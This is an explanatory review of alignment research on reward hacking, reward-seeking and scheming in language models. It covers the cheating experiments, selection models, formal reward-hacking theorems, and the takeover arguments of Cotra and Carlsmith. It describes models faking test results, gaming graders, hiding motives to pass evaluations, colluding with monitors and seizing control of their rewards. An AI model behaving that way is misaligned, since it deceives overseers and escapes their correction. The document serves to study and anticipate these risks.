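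The researchers then fine-tuned the models that hadn't cheated on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. The models still hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but most of the larger ones were cheating within about 100 steps, and one ended up cheating 96% of the time. Llama3.1-8B never started. The fine-tuning might have done more than introduce the models to cheating, since it also taught them to imitate o4-mini's reasoning. But in another experiment, on three small models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share that cheated. Cheating increased sharply later in training when 5% of the examples cheated than when 10% or 20% did, as the calculation would predict.

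The puzzle favours honest models more than the worked example does, because its tests were correct unless the model tampered with them. As a model learned to solve the puzzles, it had less and less to gain from cheating. In the worked example, the right program fails a faulty test however well the model writes it, so the coding model can't remove the advantage of cheating by getting better at programming.

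### A disposition to find out what the grader checks

A third disposition, C, is "find out what the grader checks and satisfy it". This is close to what Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking, because the model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. In the coding example, the grader checks only the tests, so B and C both earn 1 every time and the reward doesn't lead training to favor either one.

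Geodesic prove that when two options earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more probable pulls further ahead for as long as a worse option remains. Suppose B and C earn the same top reward, with B starting at 1% and C at 0.1%. By the time A, the worse option, has fallen to 1%, B is at about 99% and C is still at about 0.1%. An initial difference that came from pretraining or chance has decided which disposition the model ends up with. Geodesic make the same point with an aligned and a misaligned motive that produce the same behaviour in training. Their simulated runs look identical until they test the models in a new situation, where some behave well and others badly.

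C does better when graders err in different ways. Suppose training covers $N$ environments, and each step draws on all of them equally. In one the tests are faulty, in another a rater likes long answers, in a third a reward model likes bullet points, and so on. Each error has its own narrow habit that profits from it and is useless elsewhere, whereas C works everywhere. Every environment strengthens the same C, but only one environment in $N$ strengthens any given habit. Since a rare option takes off after a time roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability, C takes off first if

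$$N > \frac{p_B}{p_C}$$

where $p_B$ is the starting probability of each narrow habit in its own environment and $p_C$ is that of C. With the numbers above, the threshold is ten. If there are nine environments, the habits end up at about 98% and C at about 1%. If there are eleven, C ends up at about 96%.

This calculation favors C because it assumes that whatever the model learns about satisfying one grader carries over completely to the others, that habits don't carry over at all, and that C works perfectly from the start. $N$ counts kinds of error, not tasks. A thousand programming tasks whose tests all go wrong in the same way count as one environment, because the same habit is rewarded in all of them.

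*Physics of RL*, published in March 2026, studies a more flexible version of this race. It sorts a model's attempts into those in which it reasons about getting reward and those in which it doesn't. The average reward in one environment is then

$$q\,u + (1-q)\,v$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model reasons about reward, $u$ is its average reward when it does, and $v$ is its average reward when it doesn't. Training raises $q$ when $u$ is higher than $v$ and lowers it when $v$ is higher. Meanwhile $u$ and $v$ both improve with practice, and could eventually become equally good. So reward-seeking can win in a single environment if $u$ starts higher and $v$ doesn't catch up in time, or if $u$ simply improves faster. (Christiano's argument against Turner amounts to saying that $u$ will be higher for a model that understands the world well.)

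With many environments, the outcome also depends on how well each kind of learning transfers. If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage and transfers well while local skills hardly transfer, reward-seeking comes to dominate given enough environments. The rarer it is at first, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. These are the "scaling laws" of the post's subtitle. They also hold in simulations where environments differ and learning transfers better between similar ones, as long as reward-seeking is more effective on average and transfers no worse than local skills.

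These are simulations of equations, and nobody has fitted them to the training of a language model. The post lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that skill gained without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward. Dropping that assumption would favour reward-seeking. A commenter countered that thinking about reward may not be worth the extra effort if it only works when the model is also skilled at the task. Mallen liked the idea that a model learns faster with some motives than with others, but suggested that narrow drives might bring the best strategies to mind more readily than reasoning about reward. Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between environments. Diverse training favours anything general, including honest skills, and it favours C over them only to the extent that graders make mistakes.

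### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies similar reasoning to motives in general. It defines a cognitive pattern as any computation inside the model that influences the model's actions. Training selects a pattern if the actions it causes lead training to give it more influence. Mallen and Shlegeris use a causal graph to work out which patterns are selected. In the graph for a coding model, the model's actions affect which tests it passes and what score a reward model gives it. Both affect the reward for the episode, which affects how much influence the pattern has once the company deploys the model. That influence then affects what the pattern can bring about, such as long-term power.

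Someone can then place a motive on the graph and ask whether pursuing it would increase the pattern's own influence. The answer sometimes depends on what the model can do. Suppose a model wants the reward number in the log files to be high. Training strengthens this motive if the model's best option is to pass the tests, but not if it can edit the files without affecting the reward that training uses.

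Three families of motive do as well as possible on this graph:

- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that closely causes it. Reward-seekers belong here, and so does a model that wants to be deployed.
- *Schemers* want something that being selected would help bring about. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run needs influence in deployment to make them, so it performs well in training.
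- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives and habits that together earn the maximum reward. B could be one ingredient, alongside a taste for whatever the reward model likes.

Schemers seem the most likely of these to seek power after training. The motive that developers intended isn't on the list, because a model that does only what people want misses some reward when the grader is flawed, as A does in the coding example. Training could still produce that motive, since it rarely pushes a model all the way to the highest possible reward. A mostly well-meaning model might also pick up a few bad habits that earn the missing reward. Developers can make the intended motive more competitive by repairing the grader or changing what they ask for. If they say in the prompt that passing the tests is all that counts, which is a form of inoculation prompting, A also earns 1 and B loses its advantage.

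Mallen and Shlegeris choose between the families using what they call implicit priors, meaning everything other than selection that makes a motive more or less likely. These have the same role as the starting probability in the coding example. Pretraining is probably the largest one today. During training, current models seem to fail to learn many hacks that would have earned reward, because they never try them.

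Other priors conflict. Fitness-seeking and scheming might each take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits. A schemer could have far more possible goals than a fitness-seeker, which might favour scheming, although one reader objected that such counting is worthless without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. Habits are quicker to use than reasoning about reward, which is quicker than reasoning about how reward would serve some distant goal. A schemer that only ever needs to chase reward might lose its original goal from disuse and become a reward-seeker. Nobody knows how to weigh these priors, so the model is more useful for generating candidates than for choosing among them.

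Mallen and Shlegeris admit that their model also isn't much help in predicting the result of training if the order of events matters a lot. Suppose the grader catches and penalises an AI's first few attempts at a hack. The AI might stop trying anything of the kind, and so never discover a subtler version that would have worked. They think this sort of path dependence is somewhat plausible. Geodesic's small-sample simulations show a mild form of it, since runs from the same start end differently.

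Developers test models before release and retrain those they dislike. They could, for example, credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that developers would then try to train the tendency out. A model that aims to be deployed would refuse, and so would a competent schemer. This testing is meant to favour good motives, and sometimes it will, but it can also remove the reward-seekers and leave models that are better at hiding their motives. If developers keep adjusting training until a model passes, they may also teach it to recognise tests and behave well in them, which Mallen and Shlegeris think happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

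Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recommended the essay but said it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Mallen has since agreed that reflection might be the most important influence. A capable model might notice its habits for pleasing graders and reflect on them. It could decide that they are cheating and try to resist them, or conclude that approval is what it wanted all along. The graph can't predict which, because models that behaved the same way throughout training could reach either conclusion.

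### What the formal results prove

Several groups have proved theorems about imperfect rewards, and these results help show how easily a grader's errors can produce unwanted behavior in a policy. The theorems concern what policies do and how well they score, so they apply equally to reward-seekers and to bundles of habits.

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is completely safe to train on a proxy, meaning a reward function that stands in for the true one. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite ways:

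$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a policy's expected total reward under each function. For example, the owner of a three-room house cares equally about every room but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot then prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. If the owner rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, and it must follow a fixed plan, the robot never prefers one plan to another that the owner likes better.

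The second proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and cleans half a room on average. One that always cleans just the kitchen scores zero on the proxy but cleans a whole room. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help. But if the list of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists.

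So practically every real grader is hackable, but the definition counts any reversal, including ones that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change would score badly on dishes and very well on what people care about, but the robot is unlikely to find it by accident. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Their proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

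*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to addressing how often training runs into trouble. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates show how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both. Eventually the path hits a face and has to turn along it, which may still increase the proxy but reduce the true reward. Geodesic's simulated model followed the same rise and fall in true reward, going from failure to a faithful solution and then to the hack.

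In small artificial environments such as grids and random mazes of states, Karwowski and colleagues found such a fall in 19.3% of their experiments. They also give a stopping rule that provably prevents the fall if the developer has a correct upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Under this rule, the developer stops training once the proxy improves too slowly for each unit of change in behaviour. Following the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It isn't clear how anyone would establish the limit for a language model whose developers can't measure what they really want.

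Even when the angle is small, the error can lead to the worst possible result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an environment where this happens. An agent starts in an ordinary state that gives a reward of 0 and is hard to leave. It can move from there to a stepping stone that gives −1, then to a goal that gives a large reward, say 1,000, and then back to the ordinary state. If each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds one time in a hundred, an agent that repeats this loop earns about 9.8 per step on average. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 50 for the stepping stone, because people tend to approve of progress. Repeating the loop earns about 10.3 per step from the proxy, but staying on the stepping stone forever earns 50 per step. The true reward for staying there is −1 per step, which is the lowest any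 policy can get.

This happens because the agent can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely but can't return to the goal often. The theorem covers only this one environment and assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the proxy. But the error is realistic. Marklund and colleagues show that a standard way of learning rewards from people's choices can assign reward to states that only make later reward likely, if people choose partly based on what they expect to come next. They cite an agent trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

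### A changed belief instead of a changed motive

The coding example assumed that training changes what the model tries to do, but Mallen and Shlegeris raise another possibility in a footnote. Suppose a well-meaning model loses reward because it refuses to write the answer a faulty test expects directly into the program, which is called hardcoding. Training might make the model want to hardcode answers, or it might leave the model's motive unchanged and make it believe that the developers wanted hardcoding.

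A model with the new belief would still do what it thought it was asked to do, but it would interpret a request for a program as a request for a program that passes the tests. It would get a reward of 1 every time, just as a model acting on B would, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

The models differ in what they know. The risk argument began with a model that understands what people intend but does something else. A model that has come to believe that people want hardcoded answers no longer understands what they intend, at least in these cases. Bensinger's slogan doesn't fit this model, which cares what people want but is wrong about it. Its mistake should also be much easier to fix, because someone can tell it what people actually want. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that the two possibilities would lead to different behavior if developers convinced the model that they don't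 want hardcoded outputs. The mistaken model would stop hardcoding, a model acting on B would continue, and one acting on C would continue unless it also thought that the grader had changed.

It is hard to say which change is more likely, and it may vary by case. Language models are trained on a lot of text about what programmers want, so further training would have to overcome a lot of evidence to make one believe that people like fake results. This would be easier where the request is ambiguous, because someone who supplies an odd test may really want a program that satisfies it. The belief could also be narrow and roughly true, such as that people who set exercises like these want the tests to pass. That would do little harm unless the model applied it to ordinary users.

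Whether a belief or a motive explains an action can also be less clear than the example suggests, as Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge. Suppose the developers tell the model that they don't want hardcoded answers, but it concludes that they can't mean it because they keep rewarding such answers. If no correction can change that belief, it is hard to distinguish from a motive in practice. Training on many graders with different errors might produce such a belief, because the single belief that people want whatever the grader checks would cover all the errors more simply than a separate false belief for each. A model with that single belief would behave very much like C.

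Even a model that would accept correction can be corrected only if somebody notices the error. If nobody notices that the test has the invoices in the wrong order, a model that is mistaken about what the user wants and a model that doesn't care will write the same wrong program.

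## Arguments that takeover can follow without any wish for reward

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) is one of the most detailed attempts to explain how AI could go from sorting invoices the wrong way round to taking over. Cotra, who wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, argues that a takeover is more likely than not if companies keep scaling up ordinary training on human feedback and take only the obvious precautions. She argues that this holds whether or not the model ends up wanting reward. If she is right, the case for worrying about takeover doesn't depend on refuting Turner.

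### From pleasing graders to seizing control

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people working at computers. Magma then uses reinforcement learning to train it on a very wide range of tasks, from writing software to giving business advice, with scores from people and automatic measures. Cotra assumes that this makes Alex good enough to do frontier science on its own. She also assumes that Magma doesn't stop before copies of Alex could together defeat humanity, and that its safety work amounts to finding bad behaviour and training it out. She wants to know what would happen without special precautions, and doesn't claim that Magma's recklessness is realistic.

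Alex comes to understand its own situation very well. Cotra compares it to an English student who knows how the professor's politics affect the grades. When graders hold a false belief and Alex knows it is false, Alex gets more reward by telling them what they already believe. A model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, for example, would have lost reward by explaining that the Earth goes round the Sun. Alex can also improve the results people notice, such as a supply chain's day-to-day efficiency, while making the chain less resilient to rare shortages.

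Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its developers, and knowingly disregards what they intended whenever doing so gets more reward. Better grading helps only up to a point. If Magma hires wiser graders, Alex gets more reward by finding the mistakes they still make. Even if Magma somehow removed every such opportunity, honesty would be rewarded only as much as playing the training game.

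This is roughly disposition C from the coding example, "find out what the grader checks and satisfy it", in a much more capable model. Cotra doesn't think it is catastrophic in itself. Consultants and politicians routinely tell white lies and put their effort where people can see it, and she writes that if Alex did only that, it wouldn't "necessarily rise to the level of an existential threat".

Her scenario becomes dangerous when Magma deploys Alex. Magma runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, which speed up research, including research that makes the copies better and more numerous. People at Magma soon understand what is happening about as well as someone from 1700 would understand a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they base rewards on crude signs such as whether profits are rising.

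Suppose first that Alex wants reward. People can't give it the maximum every time, because training would then have nothing to improve, but Alex could give itself the maximum if it permanently controlled its own rewards. Once a takeover is likely enough to work, attempting one has a higher expected reward than continuing to please people. If Alex cares about a number in a data centre, it seizes and defends the data centre, and if it cares about the scores that people enter, it can take those people hostage. Cotra stresses that Alex has generalised *well*, since it is still doing what it was trained to do.

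Cotra also finds it very plausible that Alex would want things other than reward. Its motives might be as remote from reward as people's are from genetic fitness. Magma would then be like someone trying to control an advanced alien species with rewards and punishments, while deciding which of the aliens continue to exist. Cotra argues that the aliens would probably get more of whatever they want if people did not have that control, so Alex would take over in this case too.

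### What has to take the place of reward

The comparison with aliens assumes that the model, like an alien species, has projects of its own that human control would frustrate. A model that fakes test results whenever a program is hard to write may have none. Cotra takes it as a premise that Alex can make creative plans for open-ended goals, because Magma will want that ability and train for it. She doesn't try to derive Alex's long-range goals from grader errors, and a model could be very good at planning for whatever goal a user sets without having a long-range goal of its own.

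Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI takeover, separates the conditions an AI would have to meet before it sought power in this way. Some concern how it acts. It has to make plans, and the plans have to drive its behaviour, which isn't guaranteed even in a language model that can write an excellent plan when asked. It also has to consider taking power as an option, and stick to a plan long enough to carry it out.

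Other conditions for takeover concern what the AI wants. It has to care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. If it has ten minutes to finish a piece of code, it might in principle benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it doesn't have time.

Finally, taking power has to look better to the AI than the best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live abroad under a false name. Carlsmith describes her choice in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let $S$ be the value to her of carrying on with her job, $A$ the value of having the money in her new life, $I$ how much she minds what she has to do to get it, and $F$ how bad it would be to fail. If she succeeds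 with probability $p$, she should steal when

$$p\,(A - I) - (1-p)\,F > S$$

Suppose $A$ is 100, $F$ is 50 and $S$ is 40. If she has no scruples ($I$ is zero), she steals when her chance of success is above 60%. If $I$ is 30, the threshold rises to 75%. If $I$ is 70, she doesn't steal even when success is certain.

When Cotra writes that almost any motive would be better served without human control, she is arguing that $A$ is greater than $S$. Her argument is an instance of instrumental convergence, the general idea that power helps with most goals. But $A$ being greater than $S$ is enough for a takeover only if $p$ is close to 1 and $I$ is close to zero. Carlsmith thinks that older writers on AI risk could neglect the other terms because they imagined an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", which could take over very easily in many ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure,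 and if it objects to one way of taking over, it can choose another.

Cotra's assumptions put Alex in about this position. Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible, but far from certain, that the first superintelligent AI would be in this position too if progress is very fast. By then there would be many slightly weaker AIs, and developers could use some of them to guard the new one. This isn't entirely reassuring, since the guards might help it take power or pursue their own aims. He expects that people will eventually have to rely on powerful AIs either lacking good opportunities to take power or choosing not to use them.

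An AI also can't always get around its own objections by changing its plan. A model that objects to killing people might find a way to take over without killing anyone, but one that objects to taking control away from people would object to every takeover plan. So even if an AI has a decisive advantage, a lot depends on whether training produces the broader objection.

### Benevolent motives and moral constraints

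Cotra grants that Alex might actually want to help people, but doesn't think Magma should count on it. If Alex had acted directly on that wish, it would have missed reward wherever graders were wrong, and training would have pushed it away from the wish, or at least from acting on it. If the wish survived, it was probably because Alex decided to play the training game in order to help people later. But Alex would have behaved the same way with almost any other long-range goal, so training would not particularly favour benevolence.

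She adds that a drive to help is more likely than a random wish for paperclips, because it would have earned reward early on, before Alex understood its situation. But so would drives to understand the world or to finish tasks quickly.

This reply is weaker against the model Mallen and Shlegeris describe, which mostly means well but has a few bad habits. That model fits the selection claim as well as Cotra's Alex does. Her reply also partly brings back the pursuit of reward, which this version of the argument was meant to do without, because a benevolent Alex that plays the training game still pursues reward, if only as a means.

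Cotra's critics have also suggested that Alex might have moral scruples. Few people are psychopaths, so perhaps few models would be willing to do great harm. Cotra answers that most people have never been in Alex's position. People under the near-absolute control of a group that didn't share their values wouldn't have to be psychopaths to rebel. Alex might well try to limit casualties, but Cotra thinks it would leave people in charge only if it had an extreme form of rule-following, closer to Stockholm syndrome than to ordinary decency.

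The comparison with a subject population is persuasive if Alex already has interests that conflict with Magma's, which is part of what the argument has to establish. People who rebel were usually not shaped from the beginning by the training they rebel against. Magma would presumably also be trying to instil in Alex a settled objection to taking control from people.

A commenter on Cotra's essay called Not Relevant argued that graders make many mistakes but are very unlikely to reward an AI for disempowering them in any way they can recover from, or for making them predictably miserable. If these things never earn reward, an aversion to them should become a major part of what Alex learns. Cotra agreed that nothing in the lab would directly reward anything like killing everyone, and said that the bad actions rewarded there are subtle ones that people don't notice. Alex would have to work out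 for itself, in a situation unlike any in its training, that seizing the data centre was now the best way to get what it wanted. She expects Alex to make this inference because developers want future systems to generalise in this way.

The selection claim doesn't directly support the part of the argument about inhibitions. Training strengthens whatever scores well where graders err, and takeover attempts are among the behaviors graders are most likely to judge correctly. The claim could support that part indirectly if rewarding many small deceptions also weakened larger scruples.

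Some people hope that Alex would develop an aversion to cheating early, while it was still too clumsy to cheat without getting caught, and then keep it, much as children who learn not to steal mostly grow into adults who don't. Cotra doubts that such an aversion would survive consistent rewards for deception. She also points out that Alex, unlike a child, has read papers on reinforcement learning before its own training by that method begins, so it might start trying to maximise reward almost immediately. Her second objection applies only if Alex wants reward.

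Alex could also misjudge its chances and attempt a takeover too soon. Magma would probably respond by giving the attempt a large negative reward and searching its records for anything similar. Cotra expects this to make Alex more patient rather than more obedient, since it would learn to avoid anything that people might discover and punish later. In the inequality, a larger $F$ means that Alex waits for a larger $p$. This would delay an attempt and make it less likely, but it would also give people fewer warnings.

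### Scores that change after the fact

Turner asked Cotra why anyone should expect Alex to value reward for its own sake. She replied that she was agnostic about this and that her claim was about behaviour. She argued that, in training, a strategy of working out how to get the most reward beats one of always doing the nice thing, and that models with many different motives could adopt the better strategy. Turner still maintained that an agent wouldn't adopt it unless it already wanted reward, and pointed out that neuroscientists know they could stimulate their own brains' reward circuits but don't.

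Cotra's answer works reasonably well for the lab, where models with different motives may all behave alike. It is less helpful for the takeover, which happens outside the lab, where different motives could lead to different behaviour. To extend her answer to the takeover, she needs a feature that most of the surviving motives share, such as a long horizon.

She gave a reason to expect long horizons in her exchange with Not Relevant. Not Relevant had argued that a takeover would conflict with values Alex had learned in training, such as not harming people. Developers often discover later that they gave the wrong reward, and she said the natural response is to correct the score and train on the corrected one. Suppose Alex fakes the results of an experiment and scores 1, but an audit a month later cuts that to 0. If it had admitted the experiment failed, it would have scored 0.3, and the audit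 would have raised that to 0.6. Training on the final scores favours the admission, even though it scored lower at first. If developers do this regularly, they select for models that act with distant consequences in mind.

Cotra acknowledged that this would help somewhat, because it would discourage Alex from fooling whoever was grading it. But a model of this kind might also accept low scores for a while if it expected to gain control of the data centre and set the scores itself. Carl Shulman, another commenter, suggested that Alex might even worry that other AIs could take over without its help and lower its past rewards as punishment.

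Cotra had offered these stories to defend the claim that Alex would seize control even if it didn't value reward. Not Relevant objected that the model in the stories did value reward, and that a model that had learned "don't hurt people" would have no interest in edited scores. Cotra answered that the model didn't have to care about scores. It could care about something that high scores bring about, such as having more copies of itself, or about some distant goal that required it to stay around. Correcting rewards long after the act would strengthen any of these motives.

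Not Relevant partly conceded. The argument was convincing, they said, that models would come to value things over longer periods, but not that those things would be anything worse than a long-term version of "make humans smile more". This seems about right. Late corrections could extend the horizon of whatever a model already cares about, but they don't determine what that is. In the example of the failed experiment, they would also strengthen a plain dislike of faking results, which needs no horizon at all. (A long-range wish to make people smile isn't necessarily safe either, since a model might decide that it could arrange more smiles if it were in charge.)

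Cotra thinks training would favor other motives over "help humans" because they are more reliable guides to the final score. In nearly every complicated task, she argued, a model can do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being a little less than forthright. Not Relevant found this convincing too, but asked whether Alex would learn each small manipulation separately, as a narrow habit, or work them out by reasoning about reward, as in disposition C. If Alex learns narrow habits, it may manipulate its graders constantly without having a goal that would lead it to take over.

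### How far a goal can be from the training data

Richard Ngo, whose own version of the risk argument doesn't specify the model's goal, agreed with Cotra that training pushes models somewhat towards reward-like goals. But he asked how much selection it takes before a model learns goals that are only abstractly related to its training data, rather than goals about fairly concrete things that occur in it. People's goals are heavily biased towards things they can observe. Ngo thought that while there are still many easy ways to make a model more successful, it matters a lot how easily the model can learn a given goal from what it sees.

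Cotra had treated a model that wants reward as close to a best case. She reasoned that if even a model that generalised "correctly" would take over, one with stranger goals would be no safer. Ngo strongly disagreed, because he did not find it so implausible that a model could simply learn human values. He also thought it was harder to say what wanting reward would mean on a large scale than what wanting money would mean. Cotra replied that reward seemed quite concrete to her, since an AI could easily consider how much reward an episode would get if its developers used the episode for training. Someone else objected that reward normally arrives only after a model has acted, whereas the model can see a coin or a finishing line while it is deciding.

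Ngo's question is at least as hard to answer if the argument does not assume that the model wants reward. If reward is too abstract for a model to learn to want, a goal about the world several decades from now may be too abstract as well, especially if each training task lasts an hour. Reward is at least connected to every task.

One researcher, who otherwise defends Cotra's use of the word "reward", thinks a fairly basic precaution might prevent the takeover in her scenario. Magma could label examples of bad actions and train another copy of Alex to flag them. If models learn to pursue whatever did well in training, the copy should learn to flag bad actions. Alex might try to confuse the copy with peculiar inputs, and the copy would reliably flag only actions that people would have recognised as bad. But with this precaution, a takeover would require egregious mistakes by the overseers.

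This precaution seems most promising if Alex wants reward, because the monitoring copy earns reward by reporting Alex. If both copies share a long-term goal that human control obstructs, the monitoring copy has a reason to keep quiet. The researcher who suggested the monitor attributes about half of the existential risk from misaligned AI to scheming and about half to other problems.

### Scheming

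A schemer performs well in training to gain power later, so it need not want reward for its own sake. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) is the fullest assessment of how likely schemers are. It considers a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than people, understands its situation, and was trained by ordinary methods, meaning pretraining followed by human feedback on varied and lengthy real-world tasks. Carlsmith roughly estimates a 25% chance that such a model would be performing well in substantial part because it was seeking power. He emphasises that this number is a gut feeling, not a calculation.

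According to Carlsmith, a model must meet three conditions to scheme. It must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the episode, which he defines as the period whose consequences training actually pushes the model to care about. And it must believe that getting reward now will help it gain power later. He thinks capable models that work in the real world are likely to meet the first condition, but he is much less sure about the other two.

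Developers can lengthen the episode without noticing. Carlsmith gives the example of correcting rewards late. If a model cares about a score that someone might edit next year, it has a reason to control the database for as long as the database exists.

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting schemers is that so many goals would lead a model to scheme. If performing well in training is a good way to gain power, it serves almost any ambitious long-term goal. Only a few goals would lead a model to perform just as well for other reasons. Training might therefore produce a schemer's goal by accident, particularly since goals don't obviously come with time limits. Or it might produce one because that was the easiest way to raise the score. This second route requires a series of tiny changes that each increase the reward, and Carlsmith isn't sure one exists. He doesn't rule it out, because people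 have made similar, mistaken arguments that eyes couldn't evolve.

Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is some reason that training would avoid it. This is vaguer than inferring that schemers are likely just because more possible goals lead to scheming. He doesn't make that inference, because training might be more likely to produce some kinds of model than others. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food tonight because he prefers it.

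Scheming may not work. Schemers usually want to protect their goals from training, but training keeps adjusting a model even while it performs well. Carlsmith imagines spending a million years stacking bricks in the desert to earn a fortune for charity, while a machine constantly adjusts his brain to make him better at it. He might well end up caring mostly about bricks, or at least favoring very different charities. Also, once a model is scheming, its behavior in training doesn't depend on what its goal is, so the goal could drift without affecting the score.

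The payoff may also be distant and uncertain. Suppose GPT-6 is too weak to escape but GPT-8 will be strong enough. GPT-6 then has to influence the values of GPT-7, which has to influence the values of GPT-8, while developers intervene at each stage. Carlsmith notes that AIs might overcome this by cooperating, or by already having similar values. A very ambitious model might also accept poor odds.

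Training may select against schemers as well. Before a model understands that it is in training, a long-range goal lowers its reward whenever it gives up something now for a later benefit. Once it understands that it is being trained, a schemer needs extra reasoning to work out why it should perform well and to check whether it is time to defect. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith supposes that a model can take up to 10,000 steps of reasoning per input and that deciding to seek reward takes ten, or 0.1% of the total. He estimates that a simpler goal might save the schemer at most 0.0001% of its parameters. He doesn't put much trust in the exact figures, and steps and parameters are only loosely comparable, but he thinks the extra reasoning probably hurts the schemer more than the simpler goal helps it.

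If there is steady selection against schemers, the number of possible goals matters much less. Even if $2^{100}$ goals led to scheming for every one that didn't, a hundred updates that each ruled out half of the remaining scheming goals would cancel the difference, and a hundred updates is few by the standards of modern training. But training can only select against schemers if they differ from other models in a way that affects the updates, and a schemer that performs perfectly differs only in the computation its reasoning uses.

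A schemer would do what even a perfect grader wanted for as long as that helped it gain power, so scheming can lead to takeover without any grader mistakes, even if the selection claim is irrelevant. The schemer would still pursue reward as a means to power.

### Models that never aimed at reward

One route to takeover involves no pursuit of reward, even as a means. Carlsmith describes models that neither scheme nor try to please the grader in training, but have slightly wrong goals and attempt a takeover only later. They might do so after gaining options they never had in training, or after reflecting on their goals and reinterpreting them. For example, a model that helps with scientific research might learn to follow its curiosity because curiosity usually led to good work. Years later, it might find that it could satisfy its curiosity much better if people were not in the way.

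Carlsmith worries less about these models than about schemers, because these models aren't hiding a plan. If developers give the curious model a chance to satisfy its curiosity by doing something dishonest, it will probably do it, and the developers can then see that something is wrong. But developers still have to think of the right test and be willing to run it, and no test can safely give a model a real opportunity to take over.

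Such a model has to meet all of Carlsmith's conditions without a desire for reward to help it. Carlsmith expects companies to build in the planning, because they want AIs that can run long projects, some of which will require fairly long-range goals. Whether an AI has a real chance of success depends mainly on its capabilities and what people let it do, and much less on its motives.

The remaining premises are that the model has goals that outlast the assigned task and that it has no firm objection to taking control. Without reward pursuit, the argument depends mostly on these two premises, and the selection claim establishes neither. A grader's mistakes can teach a model to deceive people, but they don't by themselves give it a goal that taking people's power would serve.

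## How a motive to obtain reward changes the risk

Taking power from people could help a model that wants reward, because whoever controls the grader can award the top score every time. So the reward-pursuit claim, if true, supplies much of what the selection claim leaves out. But it also gives developers a way to influence the model, since they would know what it wants and could provide it with very few resources. A reward-seeker is therefore more worrying than a model that only has bad habits, but probably less worrying than a schemer.

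### What the motive does in new tasks

*Physics of RL* notes that, in the extreme case, a model could earn high reward by memorising a table of good actions for every training environment, which wouldn't help it anywhere else. Most habits carry over to more situations than that, but not to all of them. A model that has learned to mark difficult tests "skip" can't do so when a user wants a sales forecast, because there are no tests to skip. A reward-seeker would consider how someone might score the forecast. It might notice that nobody can check the figures for a year, and that readers like confident predictions with plenty of charts.

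Suppose 10% of new tasks have a grader error that a model could exploit. If a model has only habits from training, and those habits work on a fifth of the errors, it cheats on 2% of new tasks. A reward-seeker that can find half of the errors cheats on 5%, and a successor that can find nine-tenths of them cheats on 9%. A more capable model with the old habits still cheats on about 2%. The figures are invented, but they show why the motive would matter more as models improve. A reward-seeker can exploit more errors as its abilities grow, while a model with only habits is limited by how closely new tasks resemble old ones. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes a similar point about people who want status. They now pursue it through social media followings, which did not exist when evolution shaped the desire.

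The motive could also defeat attempts to train it away. Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) describes two ways this might happen. A reward-seeker might learn that the grader rewards good conduct and behave well to get the reward, which may not carry over to work without an obvious grader. Or it might learn that graders check for honesty in one kind of task and only for results in another, and be honest only in the first. In both cases its scores on alignment tests go up while its motive stays the same.

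Apollo's researchers suspect that the motive is hard to remove from a capable model, because developers can't reward a model for not trying to get high reward. This is true when the model correctly predicts what its graders will reward, but when it guesses wrong it loses reward, and training can then weaken the motive.

An alignment test can miss bad habits too, if nothing in the test triggers them, but developers can find more of them by testing more situations. This works less well on a reward-seeker, because it would behave well in any situation where it expected good behaviour to score highly.

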